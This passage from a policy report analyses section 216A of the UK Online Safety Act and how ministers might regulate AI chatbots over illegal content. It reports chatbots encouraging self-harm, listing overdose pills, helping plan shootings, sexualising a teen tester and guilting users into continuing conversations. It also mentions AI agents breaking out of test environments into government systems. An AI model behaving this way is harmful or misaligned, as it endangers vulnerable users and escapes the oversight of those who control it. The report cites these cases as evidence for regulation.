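The critics' main objection was that the clause dealt only with illegal content. Kidron said it did nothing about chatbots that coerce or manipulate children. She reminded the Lords of Sewell Setzer, an American boy who died by suicide after a relationship with a chatbot, whose mother had come to Parliament earlier that month. Clement-Jones spoke of designs that imitate human relationships and make children emotionally dependent, many of which break no law. His example was bots that try to make users feel guilty for ending a conversation.

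Peers also cited tests of chatbots. Colville described one in which the Online Safety Act Network, a campaign group, opened a ChatGPT account in the name of a 13-year-old. Within two minutes the chatbot was discussing how to self-harm "safely", and within 40 minutes it had listed pills for an overdose. Kidron cited a report by the Centre for Countering Digital Hate, which found that eight out of ten chatbots it tested would help a user plan a shooting. A rule about illegal content might still cover some of these dangerous answers, because the Act clearly treats help with planning a terrorist attack as illegal.

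The overdose list is a harder case because the crime of helping someone to end their life depends on intent, and a chatbot has no intentions in the legal sense. Clement-Jones therefore asked ministers to promise that the regulations would remove the need to prove human intent for AI-generated content. The power lets ministers change the Act's rules about bots but does not oblige them to. Unless they do, the duties might not cover some answers that most people would assume were illegal.

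In the Commons, the Conservative MP Dame Caroline Dinenage said the government's approach was too narrow because it took illegal content down after the event. She compared this to waiting for a plane to crash before thinking about its safety features. This was unfair to the illegal content duties, which require prevention as well as removal. But she was also concerned about addictive and manipulative design, and she was right that those duties do not cover it unless it involves something illegal. Jones agreed that such features needed designing out and said it was difficult to decide what to do and how.

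The government's choice of a crime bill, which Lorna Woods had given as part of the reason for the limit, explains less than it seems to. Kidron tabled amendments to the same Bill that would have banned manipulative techniques, which she could do because she proposed to make them criminal. Ministers wanted to regulate chatbots without creating new crimes, so within this Bill they could cover only content and conduct that was already illegal.

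The government also sought a power that could help with lawful but harmful chatbots. England and Fox describe an amendment to the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill that would let ministers keep children away from particular internet services or features, potentially including generative AI. That bill also became law in April 2026. As tabled, the power covered only children's access, so it would not help an adult who had become dependent on a companion chatbot.

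## What regulations under section 216A can and cannot do

Section 216A sets out the changes ministers may make to the Online Safety Act by regulations. It came into force on 29 April 2026, the day the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* became law, but it places no duty on companies until ministers make regulations under it.

Subsection (1) lets the Secretary of State "amend any provision of this Act" for two purposes, or in connection with them. "Amend" also covers repealing a provision or applying it in a modified form. Most of the other 16 subsections give examples of what regulations may include, but ministers can go beyond these examples if they stay within the purposes.

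### The two purposes

Regulations must aim to reduce the risk of harm to individuals in the UK from illegal AI-generated content, or from people using AI services to commit or facilitate priority offences.

For the first purpose, the content must amount to an offence, as with other illegal content under the Act, but it does not have to be a priority offence. Section 216A sets aside the rule that the content must be user-generated, so a standalone chatbot's private answers can count.

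The second purpose covers cases where the chatbot's answer may be legal by itself. For example, a man might ask a chatbot to write messages in the voice of a 13-year-old and use them to groom a child. Each message may look innocent, but he has used an AI service to facilitate a priority offence. Ministers could not rely on this purpose for a chatbot that helps with crimes outside the Act's three lists of priority offences.

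The first purpose also extends beyond AI services. Illegal AI-generated images circulate on social networks that have no AI tools, and subsection (9) lets ministers apply any of the Act's rules on illegal content differently to AI-generated material, or exempt it from them. According to Parallel Parliament, Lord Clement-Jones wanted an assurance that ministers would not use the power to change the legal position of non-AI services. The enacted section contains no such restriction.

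### What counts as an AI service

An AI service is any internet service that can generate AI content, or has a part that can, whatever share of its content comes from AI. The definition covers chatbots such as Replika, ChatGPT and a bank's AI help bot, but also services that do not hold a conversation, such as image generators, email services that draft replies and search engines that write summaries. A newspaper's website becomes an AI service if it adds an AI tool that summarises articles, even if journalists write everything else on it.

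A model that someone downloads and runs on their own computer probably falls outside the definition, because nobody is providing it as an internet service. Regulations could therefore do little about a person who generates illegal images offline, although the criminal law would still apply to them.

Section 216A doesn't define AI beyond stating that it is short for "artificial intelligence". In the Lords debate on 18 March 2026, one of Baroness Kidron's supporters called this "oddly uninformative" and preferred the definition in the European Union's AI Act, which refers to machine-based systems that work with some autonomy and infer from their inputs how to produce outputs. Ministers can define "AI-generated" in the regulations. Without a definition, the owner of a help bot that picks from prewritten answers could not be sure whether the rules applied.

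Stephenson Harwood's *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws* (2026) predicts that ministers' use of the power will probably bring many more chatbots within the Act. The forecast is reasonable, but the definition shows only how far ministers could go. According to Parallel Parliament, Kidron told the Lords that officials could not guarantee the final rules would cover generative AI or search.

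### The duties ministers could impose

Subsection (4) lists existing duties that regulations could place on providers of AI services. Ministers can choose any or all of them, or write similar ones.

| Duty | User-to-user services | Search services |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the risk of illegal content | Section 9 | Section 26 |
| Reduce that risk and deal with illegal content | Section 10 | Section 27 |
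| Let people report illegal content | Section 20 | Section 31 |
| Run a complaints procedure | Section 21 | Section 32 |
| Consider freedom of expression and privacy | Section 22 | Section 33 |
| Keep records and review compliance | Section 23 | Section 34 |

The last four pairs of duties also apply to other parts of the Act, such as the protection of children from lawful content. Subsection (4) includes them only so far as they relate to illegal content.

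Some current duties, including the duty to take proactive steps to prevent people from encountering illegal content, apply only to priority illegal content. Under subsection (5), ministers could extend such duties to all illegal AI-generated content. This would matter more for a chatbot than for a social network. A network can limit the damage from an illegal post by removing it before many people see it, but a chatbot's only reader has usually seen the answer by the time anyone could report it.

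Ministers could also use regulations to extend the Act's duties on fraudulent advertisements to AI services. These duties now apply only to services in Category 1 and Category 2A, the groups for the largest user-to-user and search services. The extended duties could apply "whether or not" AI generated the advertisement, so a chatbot company that sold advertising space might have to guard against scams written by people.

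Another existing duty requires user-to-user and search services to report child sexual exploitation and abuse (CSEA) content to the National Crime Agency. Regulations could require AI services to report AI-generated CSEA content.

Regulations could let Ofcom enforce any new duties by demanding information from AI providers, investigating them and imposing financial penalties. They could also let Ofcom issue codes of practice and guidance for AI services, require it to assess the risks those services present, and require providers to pay fees towards the cost of regulation.

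Ofcom could also gain a power to order AI providers to use approved technology to find terrorism or CSEA content. The government's *ECHR seventh supplementary memorandum* (2026), which assesses the clause against the European Convention on Human Rights, accepts that this might involve scanning private communications but argues that preventing crime and protecting people from harm would justify it. Subsection (8) mentions such orders only for AI-generated material, which would mean the chatbot's answers and not what the user types. The power would still be sensitive when used on a companion app, where people may confide things they have told nobody else.

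### The limits

Jonathan Hall, the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, wrote the note *Round 2* (2026) the day after ministers published the clause. In it, he described the two purposes as the only limit on the power. They are certainly the main limit, but the words "in connection with" give ministers some room.

Hall suggested adding words to stop ministers from using the power to create criminal offences, but Parliament passed the section without an express bar.

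Section 216A's purposes rule out general duties on lawful content. The separate power over children's access is now section 214A of the Online Safety Act. Stephenson Harwood explains that it allows curfews and screen-time limits as well as age restrictions.

The same law firm treats encouraging suicide as dangerous but not illegal, although it can be a crime. Clement-Jones wanted ministers to deal with a chatbot's lack of intent by changing section 192, which covers how providers judge whether content is illegal. Ministers cannot use the section 216A power to amend the law on suicide itself, because the power extends only to the Online Safety Act.

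#### The meaning of harm

Ministers cannot amend section 234, which defines harm as physical or psychological harm. Otherwise, they could widen their power to reduce harm by changing what counts as harm.

The definition of illegal content has no similar protection. Subsection (10) lets ministers amend any definition in the Act, and subsection (14) specifically mentions the rule in section 59 about content from bots. Clement-Jones warned that such changes would in effect rewrite the Act's criminal threshold, one of his reasons for wanting a stricter parliamentary procedure. Ministers would still have to show that any change served one of the two purposes.

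#### Services based abroad

Regulations can cover AI services provided from outside the UK, but only if the regulations include tests of UK links equivalent to those for user-to-user and search services. Ministers therefore couldn't regulate a chatbot merely because people in the UK can access it.

The departments' *Delegated powers memorandum* describes only the test based on the risk of significant harm. But section 216A also requires an equivalent of the tests based on user numbers and target markets. A foreign chatbot with a significant number of UK users would therefore qualify without anyone having to show that it was dangerous.

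#### Approval by Parliament

Both Houses must approve a draft before ministers can make regulations under section 216A. Hall asked whether members would have enough independent information to judge what they were voting on. Ofcom might be well placed to provide it, but he thought Ofcom saw its job as implementing rules, not arguing for new ones.

Ministers could leave some important thresholds, such as the size at which a service takes on extra duties, to a second set of regulations. Subsection (12) allows the first set to give them that power. Both Houses must approve regulations made under section 216A(1), but this requirement does not cover the second set, so the first would need to specify how Parliament could check the second.

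The Human Rights Act 1998 also applies. The departments said in their human rights memorandum that any regulations would have to be compatible with Convention rights, including privacy and freedom of expression, but that they could not properly analyse their compatibility until they knew what the regulations would contain.

### An existing kind of service or a new one?

Ministers could amend the Act's definitions so that AI services count as user-to-user services or search services. Most of the Act's rules, including the exemptions in Schedule 1 and Ofcom's enforcement powers, would then apply without much new drafting. A company that offered both a standalone chatbot and one with web search would also have more consistent rules to follow.

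Taylor Wessing's *The applicability of the Online Safety Act to generative AI* agrees with Winston Taylor that what a provider's own chatbot produces is not user-generated. If ministers only declared every chatbot a user-to-user service, providers might therefore have to assess risks without having any duty to act on their chatbots' answers. To create that duty, regulations would also have to change what counts as illegal content for these services.

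Relabelling could also impose too many duties. The provider of a relabelled chatbot would take on the Act's duties to protect children from some lawful content, unless the regulations excluded those duties. Many campaigners would welcome them, but they would be hard to justify under a power that concerns illegal content and priority offences.

The alternative is to create a new kind of regulated service. Ministers could then choose which duties applied and define the content those duties covered to suit private conversations. But they would also have to write new exemptions, because the *Online Safety Act 2023* applies those in Schedule 1 only to user-to-user and search services. A public body's chatbot, for example, would not automatically be exempt.

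A new category would also overlap with the existing ones. An assistant with live web search could be both a search service and an AI service, and might need two risk assessments. Ministers could avoid this by removing AI services from the definition of a search service, but those services might then lose their current duties to protect children. It would be safer to keep them in that definition and let one assessment satisfy both sets of rules.

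On balance, a new category seems better suited to standalone chatbots than relabelling. Ministers would have to add so many exceptions and altered definitions that relabelling would lose much of its simplicity.

### All AI services or only some?

A rule for all AI services would treat an illegal image the same way whatever product made it. Companies could not avoid the rule by arguing that their product was an image editor, a toy or a game instead of a chatbot. Ministers would also have less need to return to Parliament when a new kind of product appeared.

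But the number of services could be very large. The government has estimated that the Act already covers at least 100,000, according to Pinsent Masons' *‘Tailored rules’ for AI chatbots ‘would add to Online Safety Act complexity’*. Adding every website with an AI help bot or writing tool would create a lot of paperwork about products that seldom generate anything illegal, and Ofcom would have to supervise them all.

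Limiting the rules to chatbots would keep down the number of services covered, but ministers would need a definition that included image generators. Sarah Jones said Kidron's definition would miss them. Subsection (15) also lets ministers narrow the rules by regulating particular tools within a service. For instance, they could cover a newspaper's image generator without covering its article summaries.

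### Exemptions and size thresholds

Ministers can exempt particular kinds of AI service from some or all of the new duties. They can also create categories with thresholds, as the Act does for the largest social networks and search engines. The departments said in their memorandum that exemptions and thresholds would keep the regulations "targeted and proportionate".

There is a good case for exempting some products because of what they do. A bank's help bot that can answer only questions about accounts is unlikely to write a terrorist manual. The case for exempting small companies is weaker. A small provider has less money for lawyers and safety staff, but its chatbot may be as capable as a large company's, and people looking for illegal material may prefer a service with fewer safeguards. Exempting small providers would also break Keir Starmer's promise to cover all chatbot providers.

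Thresholds could add duties for the largest chatbot providers instead of exempting small ones entirely. The Act already imposes basic illegal content duties on every user-to-user and search service, unless an exemption applies, and reserves some other duties for the largest. If ministers did the same for chatbots, a small provider would still have to assess and reduce its risks but could avoid, for example, the duties on fraudulent advertising.

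### Copied or tailored duties?

Copying the existing duties would give companies rules that lawyers and Ofcom already know. The departments stressed in their memorandum that consistency would provide "regulatory certainty". Copying them could also save time, since Ofcom has already written guidance and codes for these duties.

Lauro Fava, a technology lawyer at Pinsent Masons, doubted that copying the existing rules would work, because Parliament had designed them for social media and search. He expected chatbots to need a tailored set. Tailored duties could require a provider to test a model before release, block certain requests, or change the model after a user reports an illegal answer.

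Fava also warned that tailored rules would make an already complex Act more complex. He preferred laws that set an objective and let companies decide how to meet it. That approach would suit chatbots, because their safety methods change quickly, but companies would be less sure what Ofcom expected until it published a code.

Ministers would also have to decide how far a duty extends beyond the UK. Under the *Online Safety Act 2023*, the duties on a user-to-user service cover only its design, operation and use in the UK. If ministers copied this rule, a company could comply by running a stricter version of its chatbot only for UK users.

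### Two designs applied to two products

Section 216A appears to allow either broad or narrow regulations. Under a hypothetical broad design, ministers would treat every AI service as a user-to-user service and its output as potentially illegal content, and apply the existing duties with only the exemptions in Schedule 1. Under a hypothetical narrow design, they would create a category for conversational AI with tailored duties, and exempt professional tools and any service with fewer than 100,000 UK users (an illustrative figure).

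#### A small companion app

Take a companion app that is outside the Act today, with 30,000 UK users and a model rented from a large AI company.

Under the broad design, the provider would have all the illegal content duties. It would have to consider, for instance, whether users could steer the companion into sexual role play involving children, or whether the companion might encourage a suicidal user to end their life. The Act requires only proportionate steps, so Ofcom would not expect the same systems it expects of a giant social network. But the rules on removal would be hard to apply to the app, and the provider might need legal advice on what they meant for private conversations.

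The large company's rented model would probably also count as an AI service if the app reached it over the internet. This could be useful because the company can retrain the model, while the app's provider may only be able to adjust the instructions and filters. Clement-Jones wanted regulations to define who controls what in this supply chain, and to make providers document their systems and share the details with Ofcom. Without such rules, each company could say the other was responsible for an illegal answer.

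The narrow design's duties would be more suitable, but none would apply to this app because it is too small. A rival with the same model and 300,000 UK users would have to comply. If ministers applied the threshold only to extra duties, both apps would have to meet the basic ones.

#### A coding assistant

An assistant that writes software for professional programmers inside a code editor, and does not search the web or let users share anything, is also outside the Act today. It is still an AI service under section 216A because code counts as content.

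Under the broad design, a coding assistant's provider would have to assess the risk of terrorism and child abuse content, even if nearly all its customers asked only about software. There is some risk of illegal content, because many coding assistants use general models that can also write ordinary prose. A user could also ask for a copy of a bank's login page to use in a scam, and fraud is a priority offence.

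The workplace exemption might apply if a company gives the assistant to its staff, but it is often unclear who counts as the provider of a tool bought from another company.

The narrow design would exempt the coding assistant as a professional tool. This would save the provider money, but a fraudster refused by a regulated chatbot could then try the coding assistant instead. Subsection (3) treats illegal AI-generated content and the criminal use of AI services separately, so ministers could exempt coding assistants from the duties on content and still require their providers to reduce the risk of people using them for fraud.

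## The steps from the power to binding duties, and where they stand in December 2026

Six steps lie between section 216A and a duty that binds the provider of a standalone chatbot. Ministers must settle the policy, lay draft regulations before Parliament (formally present them), get both Houses' approval, and sign the regulations and bring them into force. Ofcom must write the documents that explain the duties, and providers must complete their first risk assessments. On 5 December 2026, ministers still appeared to be on the first step.

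The original illegal content duties went through similar stages between 2019 and 2025, except that ministers used a bill instead of regulations.

| Step | Who acts | What shows it is done | The original duties | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settle the policy | Ministers | A published decision on services and duties | White paper in April 2019, bill in March 2022 | A promise, but no details |
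| Lay draft regulations | Secretary of State | A draft in Parliament's records | No equivalent | No sign of a draft |
| Approve the draft | Both Houses | Each House agrees to a motion | 19 months for the whole bill | Not started |
| Make the regulations and bring them into force | Secretary of State | A signed instrument with a start date | Act passed in October 2023, duties in force in March 2025 | Not started |
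| Publish a risk register, guidance and codes | Ofcom | Final documents, with the codes in force | 16 months from first consultation to codes in force | No new duties to write about |
| Complete first risk assessments | Providers | A written assessment by the deadline | Three months, ending on 16 March 2025 | No deadline |

### What ministers have decided so far

To finish the first step, ministers would have to say which AI services they will cover and which duties they will impose. They do not seem to have announced either decision. Section 216A does not require them to consult first, although the departments responsible for it told Parliament that they needed to consult.

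The closest thing to a consultation so far is "Growing up in the online world", which ran from March to May 2026 and drew more than 116,000 responses. It covered children's lives online, including social media, screen time and chatbots. The government gave an initial response on 15 June and a fuller one in July. MLex's *AI chatbots face mandatory breaks for UK users under 18* (2026) reported the fuller response on 15 July.

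The July document, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Growing up in the online world* (2026, CP 1643), has only one short paragraph on chatbots and illegal content. The department says that the Act already covers most of the chatbots children use most, but not some others "because of the way they function". It says the government has taken powers to make all chatbots act on illegal content and will "act swiftly" to close the loophole, but gives no date.

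This was a firmer promise than the one in the March memorandum, in which the departments said they would make regulations only if the evidence supported it. By July the department had dropped that condition, but it still hadn't said whether "all chatbots" included image generators, or whether providers would face the existing duties or new ones.

The reassurance about popular chatbots may also be incomplete, because the Act may not cover answers that an assistant with live web search writes without searching. A child could therefore get an illegal answer from a chatbot that the department counts as covered, without the provider having any duty over it.

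The same part of the response exempts chatbots "typically used in business or customer service settings" from "the measures". By this the department most likely meant the new rules for children, which it had just described. If ministers also exempted these chatbots from the illegal content duties, a bank's help bot would not be covered, even though Keir Starmer had promised that the duties would apply to every provider.

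### From a draft to law

Once ministers have a policy, lawyers turn it into a draft statutory instrument, the document that contains the regulations. If both Houses approve the draft, the Secretary of State signs, or "makes", the regulations. They take effect on the date written in them, which can be later than the date of signing and can differ between duties.

The regulations that made cyberflashing (sending unwanted sexual images) and encouraging serious self-harm priority offences are a better guide to how long this takes than the original duties. They also amended the Act and needed the approval of both Houses, whereas the original duties were part of a large bill that took Parliament 19 months. Ministers laid the draft regulations on 21 October 2025, and MPs debated them in committee on 18 November, as recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Draft Online Safety Act 2023 (Priority Offences)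 (Amendment) Regulations 2025 Debate* (2025). According to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*, the regulations came into force on 8 January 2026, just over 11 weeks after ministers laid the draft.

Regulations on chatbots would probably take longer. The earlier set added two offences to existing lists, but the chatbot regulations would have to define the services, the content and the exemptions. Peers who wanted stronger rules in the Crime and Policing Bill are also likely to question them closely. Three MPs raised chatbots even in the debate on self-harm and cyberflashing, and the minister replied that the Act's coverage of chatbots was already "extensive" but that there might be further gaps.

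### Ofcom's documents and the first risk assessments

Regulations alone would not set out the practical steps a company should take. For the original duties, Ofcom produced codes of practice, guidance on how providers should assess their own risks, and a register of risks, which describes the harms found on different kinds of service. Section 216A allows regulations to extend all this work to AI services.

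Ofcom opened its first consultation on the illegal content duties on 9 November 2023, two weeks after the Online Safety Act became law. It published its final register, guidance and draft codes on 16 December 2024, 13 months later. Providers then had three months to complete their first risk assessments.

The codes also had to go through Parliament, but by a lighter procedure than the one for regulations. When Murray laid the latest changes in November 2026, he explained that if neither House objects within 40 days, Ofcom can issue the codes, and they come into force 21 days later. The 40 days do not include long parliamentary breaks. For the first codes, the 40-day period ran from mid-December to late February, and the codes came into force on 17 March 2025.

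Ofcom's chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, told MPs in October 2026 that the regulator had spent a year and a half writing codes. Until a code exists, he said, Ofcom cannot measure a company's response against it and so "cannot get to enforcement" (the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *The work of Ofcom* (2026)). This slightly overstates the law, because the duties come from the Act and a provider can meet them without following a code. But Parliament delayed the main safety duties until the first relevant codes were in force, and ministers could do the same for chatbots. At the Lords hearing on 3 November, Woods said the wait for codes was one reason it was still hard to judge how well the Act was working.

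Ofcom already has a register, guidance and codes that it could adapt, but changing a code can be slow. Ofcom first published its proposals for additional safety measures on 30 June 2025, and Murray laid the resulting amendments more than 16 months later. Cheshire also told MPs that Ofcom needed more resources for online safety, particularly because of the planned social media ban for under-16s. Ofcom would have to divide the same staff between that work and chatbots.

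The timing would also depend on how ministers design the regulations. If they made every chatbot a user-to-user service, Ofcom's existing guidance would already apply. The deadline for a first risk assessment could then come quickly, because the Act gives services that newly meet that definition three months to complete one. If ministers instead created a new category of AI service, Ofcom would need to write more material before providers knew what it expected.

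A rough estimate is that the duties would bind standalone chatbots from about August 2028. This assumes that ministers lay a draft on the last day of 2026, that it takes as long as the self-harm and cyberflashing regulations did, and that Ofcom and providers then need nearly 17 months, as they did after the original Act passed. Ofcom could shorten the timetable by consulting while Parliament considers the draft, and ministers could lengthen it by laying the draft later.

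### The report due by 31 December 2026

Section 249 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* sets the only deadline so far. The Secretary of State must lay a report before Parliament by 31 December 2026 on progress towards making regulations under section 216A. Ministers do not have to produce the report if they lay draft regulations first.

By 5 December 2026, neither the report nor draft regulations appeared to have reached Parliament. The report looks more likely, because ministers would have to settle the whole policy in less than four weeks to have draft regulations ready.

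The duty to report is weak. Section 249 does not require ministers to give a timetable, name the services they intend to cover or explain a delay. They could comply by telling Parliament that officials were still working on the policy. The deadline would not impose any duty on chatbot providers when it arrived, although the prominent date in Osborne Clarke's accurate summary might easily lead a reader to assume it would.

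Laying draft regulations before 31 December would remove the duty to report, even if the draft covered only a few services or one kind of crime. If ministers laid the draft on 31 December itself, the wording of section 249 would still require a report.

### The move to a new department

Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, wrote the foreword to the July response but is no longer in charge of the policy. By 8 September, responsibility for online safety had moved to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport under Lisa Nandy, with Ian Murray as the minister for online safety.

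Responsibility for AI moved to different departments from the one that handles online safety, so work on chatbots is now split between them. Chi Onwurah's letter of 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), addresses Kanishka Narayan as AI minister at both the Cabinet Office and the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade.

The change does not affect the legal power, which section 216A gives to "the Secretary of State". In British law that means any minister of that rank, so Nandy can make the regulations without new legislation. The practical difficulty is agreeing on who leads. Dame Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the Commons culture committee, wrote to Murray on 13 October because she could not tell which minister was responsible for AI and copyright (House of Commons, *AI and copyright*, 2026). Chatbots are a separate issue but involve the same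 departments.

Ministers have kept making promises about online safety since the move. In September, Nandy told MPs to expect the government to act "more quickly and more decisively". Besides the bill on phones and tablets, she promised to require apps used by children to stop them seeing or sharing nudity, and said ministers would explore what legislation this needed. Her statement did not mention chatbots, and neither did Murray's in November, though he told Parliament there was "more to do" on online safety. The July promise to act swiftly therefore seems to be the most recent specific commitment on chatbots and illegal content.

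### The separate rules for children

Ministers are also planning rules on children's use of chatbots, under powers in the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026. These would cover lawful conversations as well as illegal ones, but would apply only where the user is under 18. In early December, ministers had promised both these rules and the illegal content duties for standalone chatbots, but had not yet made either.

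In June, the government said it would keep under-18s off chatbot services that mainly offer sexualised content. Other chatbots would have to switch off sexually explicit features and sexual role play for children. In July, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology added mandatory breaks for all under-18s. It postponed deciding the length and frequency of the breaks until an expert panel chaired by Professor Russell Viner had given its advice.

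The breaks are a response to worries about emotional dependence. In the full consultation, 80% of respondents saw particular risks in chatbots that mimic friendship, as did 68% of the 16 to 21-year-olds who answered the children's version. Respondents chose to take part, so these figures are not a reliable measure of public opinion. The consultation also could not show whether a pause would make a lonely teenager less attached to a companion app.

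The department was less definite about chatbots that give children harmful mental health advice. It said it would work with regulators and consider every option, including banning children from some services if other safeguards were not enough. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency can already act against some chatbots that claim to diagnose or treat a mental health condition, because they may count as medical devices.

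The rules for children could affect far more conversations than closing the illegal content loophole. Ofcom reported on 24 November that eight in ten UK children now use AI chatbots. If the department is right that the Act already covers most of the chatbots popular with children, regulations under section 216A would mainly reach the remaining chatbots and the parts of popular assistants that the Act doesn't cover. Mandatory breaks would apply to children whether or not the Act already covers the chatbot they use.

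Ministers are also under more pressure to act on the children's rules than on illegal content. Stephenson Harwood says the government had to report on progress on the children's rules before 29 July 2026 and must make regulations within 12 months of that report. Section 249 sets no deadline for making regulations after ministers publish their report on illegal content.

The first regulations for children will introduce the social media ban for under-16s, according to the July response, and will not deal with chatbots. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *New rules to protect children online* (2026) repeats the plan to lay these regulations by the end of 2026 and put the changes into effect in spring 2027. Kendall promised further regulations within a year of the July response. If ministers meet that deadline, a companion app might have to make teenagers take breaks before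 its provider has any duty to assess whether it produces terrorist material.

The end of 2026 appears in both timetables, so they are easy to confuse. Draft regulations on social media would not satisfy section 249 unless the same document also contained regulations under section 216A. A progress report on illegal content would not bring mandatory breaks into force.

### Calls for testing before release

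Some MPs want rules that apply before a company releases an AI system. On 18 November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* set out ten gaps in how the UK regulates AI. These included safety evidence before release and the lack of legal powers to access models and to stop dangerous ones. The committee was mainly concerned with the most capable models, after incidents in which AI agents broke out of test environments and got into government systems.

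Section 216A could meet part of this demand. Ministers can impose duties on the design of an AI service, so they could probably require a provider to test a chatbot for illegal answers before launching it in the UK. They could not use the power to require general safety tests unrelated to illegal content or priority offences. The power would also be hard to apply to a model that a company uses only in its own laboratory, because section 216A concerns internet services.

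## Carrying out an illegal content risk assessment for a chatbot

The illegal content duties begin with a written risk assessment. Under section 9 of the Act, the provider of a user-to-user service must assess how likely users are to encounter illegal content on the service, how likely people are to use it to commit or facilitate a priority offence, and how much harm could result. The assessment must be "suitable and sufficient", and the provider must keep it up to date and carry out another before any significant change to the service's design or operation. Section 26 imposes a similar duty on search services but does not require them to assess use of the service for crime.

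These duties already apply to providers of covered chatbots. Ministers could use section 216A to extend them to standalone chatbots, so the current method is the best available guide to what providers of those chatbots would have to do.

Ofcom's *Risk Assessment Guidance and Risk Profiles* (2026) recommends four steps. The provider identifies the kinds of illegal content, assesses the risk of each, chooses and records its safeguards, and then reports and reviews the results. The provider can use another method if it still reaches a separate, justified risk level for each kind of content.

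This example uses an invented companion app and invented evidence about it. The app chats in text and makes pictures on request. It has 400,000 monthly UK users, no web search and no way for users to share anything. That makes it a little larger than Novi's real companion service, which had between 100,000 and 300,000 monthly UK users in late 2025, according to SCL's *Ofcom investigates AI companion chatbot service* (2026). The app would have no illegal content duties today, so the example assumes that ministers have extended section 9 to it and made the companion's own answers count as content.

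### Eighteen kinds of content

The Act lists more than 130 priority offences, which Ofcom groups into 18 kinds of priority illegal content, ranging from terrorism and fraud to animal cruelty. There were 17 kinds until 25 June 2026, when Ofcom's *Illegal Harms updates* (2026) merged serious self-harm with suicide and added cyberflashing as a new kind.

The provider must rate each kind of priority illegal content as high, medium, low or negligible risk. A user-to-user service also needs separate ratings for grooming, child abuse images and links to them. For all other illegal content, the provider gives a single rating and need only consider offences it has some reason to expect.

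### What the risk profiles miss

A provider must take account of Ofcom's risk profiles, which list the features most strongly associated with illegal harm. The profile for user-to-user services comes with a questionnaire covering, for instance, whether the service is a social network, whether children use it, and whether it offers direct messages or livestreaming. Each "yes" adds a risk factor. Every provider must also consider its user base, business model and commercial profile, which includes whether it is a new company with few staff.

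The companion app's provider would answer "no" to nearly every question, because most are about contact between users. Children can use the app, which counts as a risk factor, but no question covers whether the service generates text or images. If the provider simply counted risk factors, the app could look safer than a small hobby forum.

Ofcom's separate table for grooming has the same weakness, because it depends largely on whether other users can contact children. The Internet Watch Foundation, which works to remove child abuse images from the internet, cites a test of a Character.AI chatbot in which the tester posed as a 15-year-old girl (IWF, 2026). The chatbot called her "cute" and "mature for her age" and asked if she was a virgin. A provider could easily miss this risk if it looked only for adults who might message children.

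Ofcom warns that the profiles are only a starting point and tells providers to add any other features that raise the risk. For the companion app, these would include image generation, romantic role play, its memory of past conversations and its tendency to agree with the user.

The risk register, which contains the evidence behind the profiles, covers generative AI in more detail. In June 2026 Ofcom added research on chatbots to the chapter on suicide and self-harm. The research highlights the risk that chatbots will give harmful answers on these subjects, or distress people who turn to them for informal mental health support. Ofcom did not add a matching question about chatbots to the profiles, so a provider that only completed the questionnaire would miss this evidence.

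### Gathering the evidence

Ofcom expects every provider to consider "core" evidence, which includes the risk profile, users' complaints, user data such as ages, past incidents, and any evidence of how well existing safeguards work. It expects "enhanced" evidence from services with more than seven million UK users, services with several risk factors for a particular harm, and any provider that cannot rate a risk confidently without it. Enhanced evidence includes product tests, moderation results, outside research, expert advice and independent audits.

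The companion app has well under seven million users and few official risk factors, but its provider would still need enhanced evidence. Complaints are a poor guide to what happens in private conversations. Someone who asks for an illegal image and gets one is unlikely to report it, and a person in a suicidal crisis may not report a dangerous answer. Product tests can find such unreported problems.

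### Scoring three harms

For each kind of content, the provider judges likelihood and impact. If the two suggest different risk levels, it has to reach an overall view. Ofcom tells providers not to apply its tables mechanically, and to choose the higher level if the evidence is inconclusive. The rating should reflect the risk that remains with existing safeguards.

| Harm | Invented evidence | Likelihood | Impact | Rating |
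|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child abuse images | Nine illegal images found in 11 months; 2,100 blocked requests | High | High | High |
| Suicide and self-harm | Dangerous answers in 11 of 500 test conversations; six complaints upheld | Medium | High | High |
| Fraud | Two crude scam messages from 200 test requests; no known cases | Low | Low | Low |

#### Child abuse images

Ofcom would normally expect a high rating if child abuse images had been present "to a significant extent". Many images in a short period would meet that description, as would smaller amounts over a significant period. Nine images in 11 months probably qualify. The blocked requests also show that people keep trying to get such images, though not how often they succeed.

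Severe harm can justify a high rating even if it affects few people, so having only 400,000 users does not rule one out. That number is below the 700,000 monthly UK users at which reach starts to suggest a medium impact in Ofcom's general table. In one of Ofcom's hypothetical examples, a file-sharing service with only 60,000 UK users and a small number of known cases rates itself high because the harm is severe and because it cannot tell how many images it has missed.

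Outside evidence supports the high rating, but less directly. Over two months in 2025, the IWF acted on 17 reports of AI-generated child abuse images on one website of chatbot characters. Most of the images showed girls aged 11 to 13. Some were in the gallery where users chose a character, so they may not have come from conversations. The case is good evidence that companion sites can attract people who want this material, but much weaker evidence of how often a companion produces it on request.

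#### Encouragement of suicide

In the invented tests, staff wrote 500 conversations in the voice of a user in distress. In 11 of them, or about 2%, the companion encouraged suicide or described a method. That may justify only a medium likelihood, but the provider should rate this harm as high risk because a single such answer could contribute to a death. The provider also knows from its own survey that many of its users are lonely, which increases the potential impact.

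This rating has a legal problem because the suicide offence requires intent. If ministers copied section 9 without addressing the intent requirement, the provider could argue that none of the 11 answers was illegal content, and might rate the risk as low on the same evidence. The high rating assumes that the regulations rule out that argument.

#### Fraud

A fraudster cannot contact other people through the app, because users cannot interact with each other. The main risk is that someone uses the companion to write scam messages and sends them elsewhere. In 200 attempts, testers got only two scam messages, both too clumsy to be much use. The provider can reasonably rate the fraud risk as low.

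The provider should not rely on the lack of complaints, however, because the victims of a scam message would probably never know that the app had written it. The low rating depends on the tests, and a general assistant that wrote fluent, persuasive messages on request might deserve a higher one.

The fraud score also shows why it matters which section ministers copy. Section 9 covers the use of a service to facilitate a priority offence, so it includes help with writing scams. Section 26 covers only the illegal content that people may encounter in or through search results. If ministers modelled the chatbot duty on section 26, the assessment could leave out much of the fraud risk, because the person reading the scam message in the app is the fraudster.

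### The legal obstacle to testing for child abuse images

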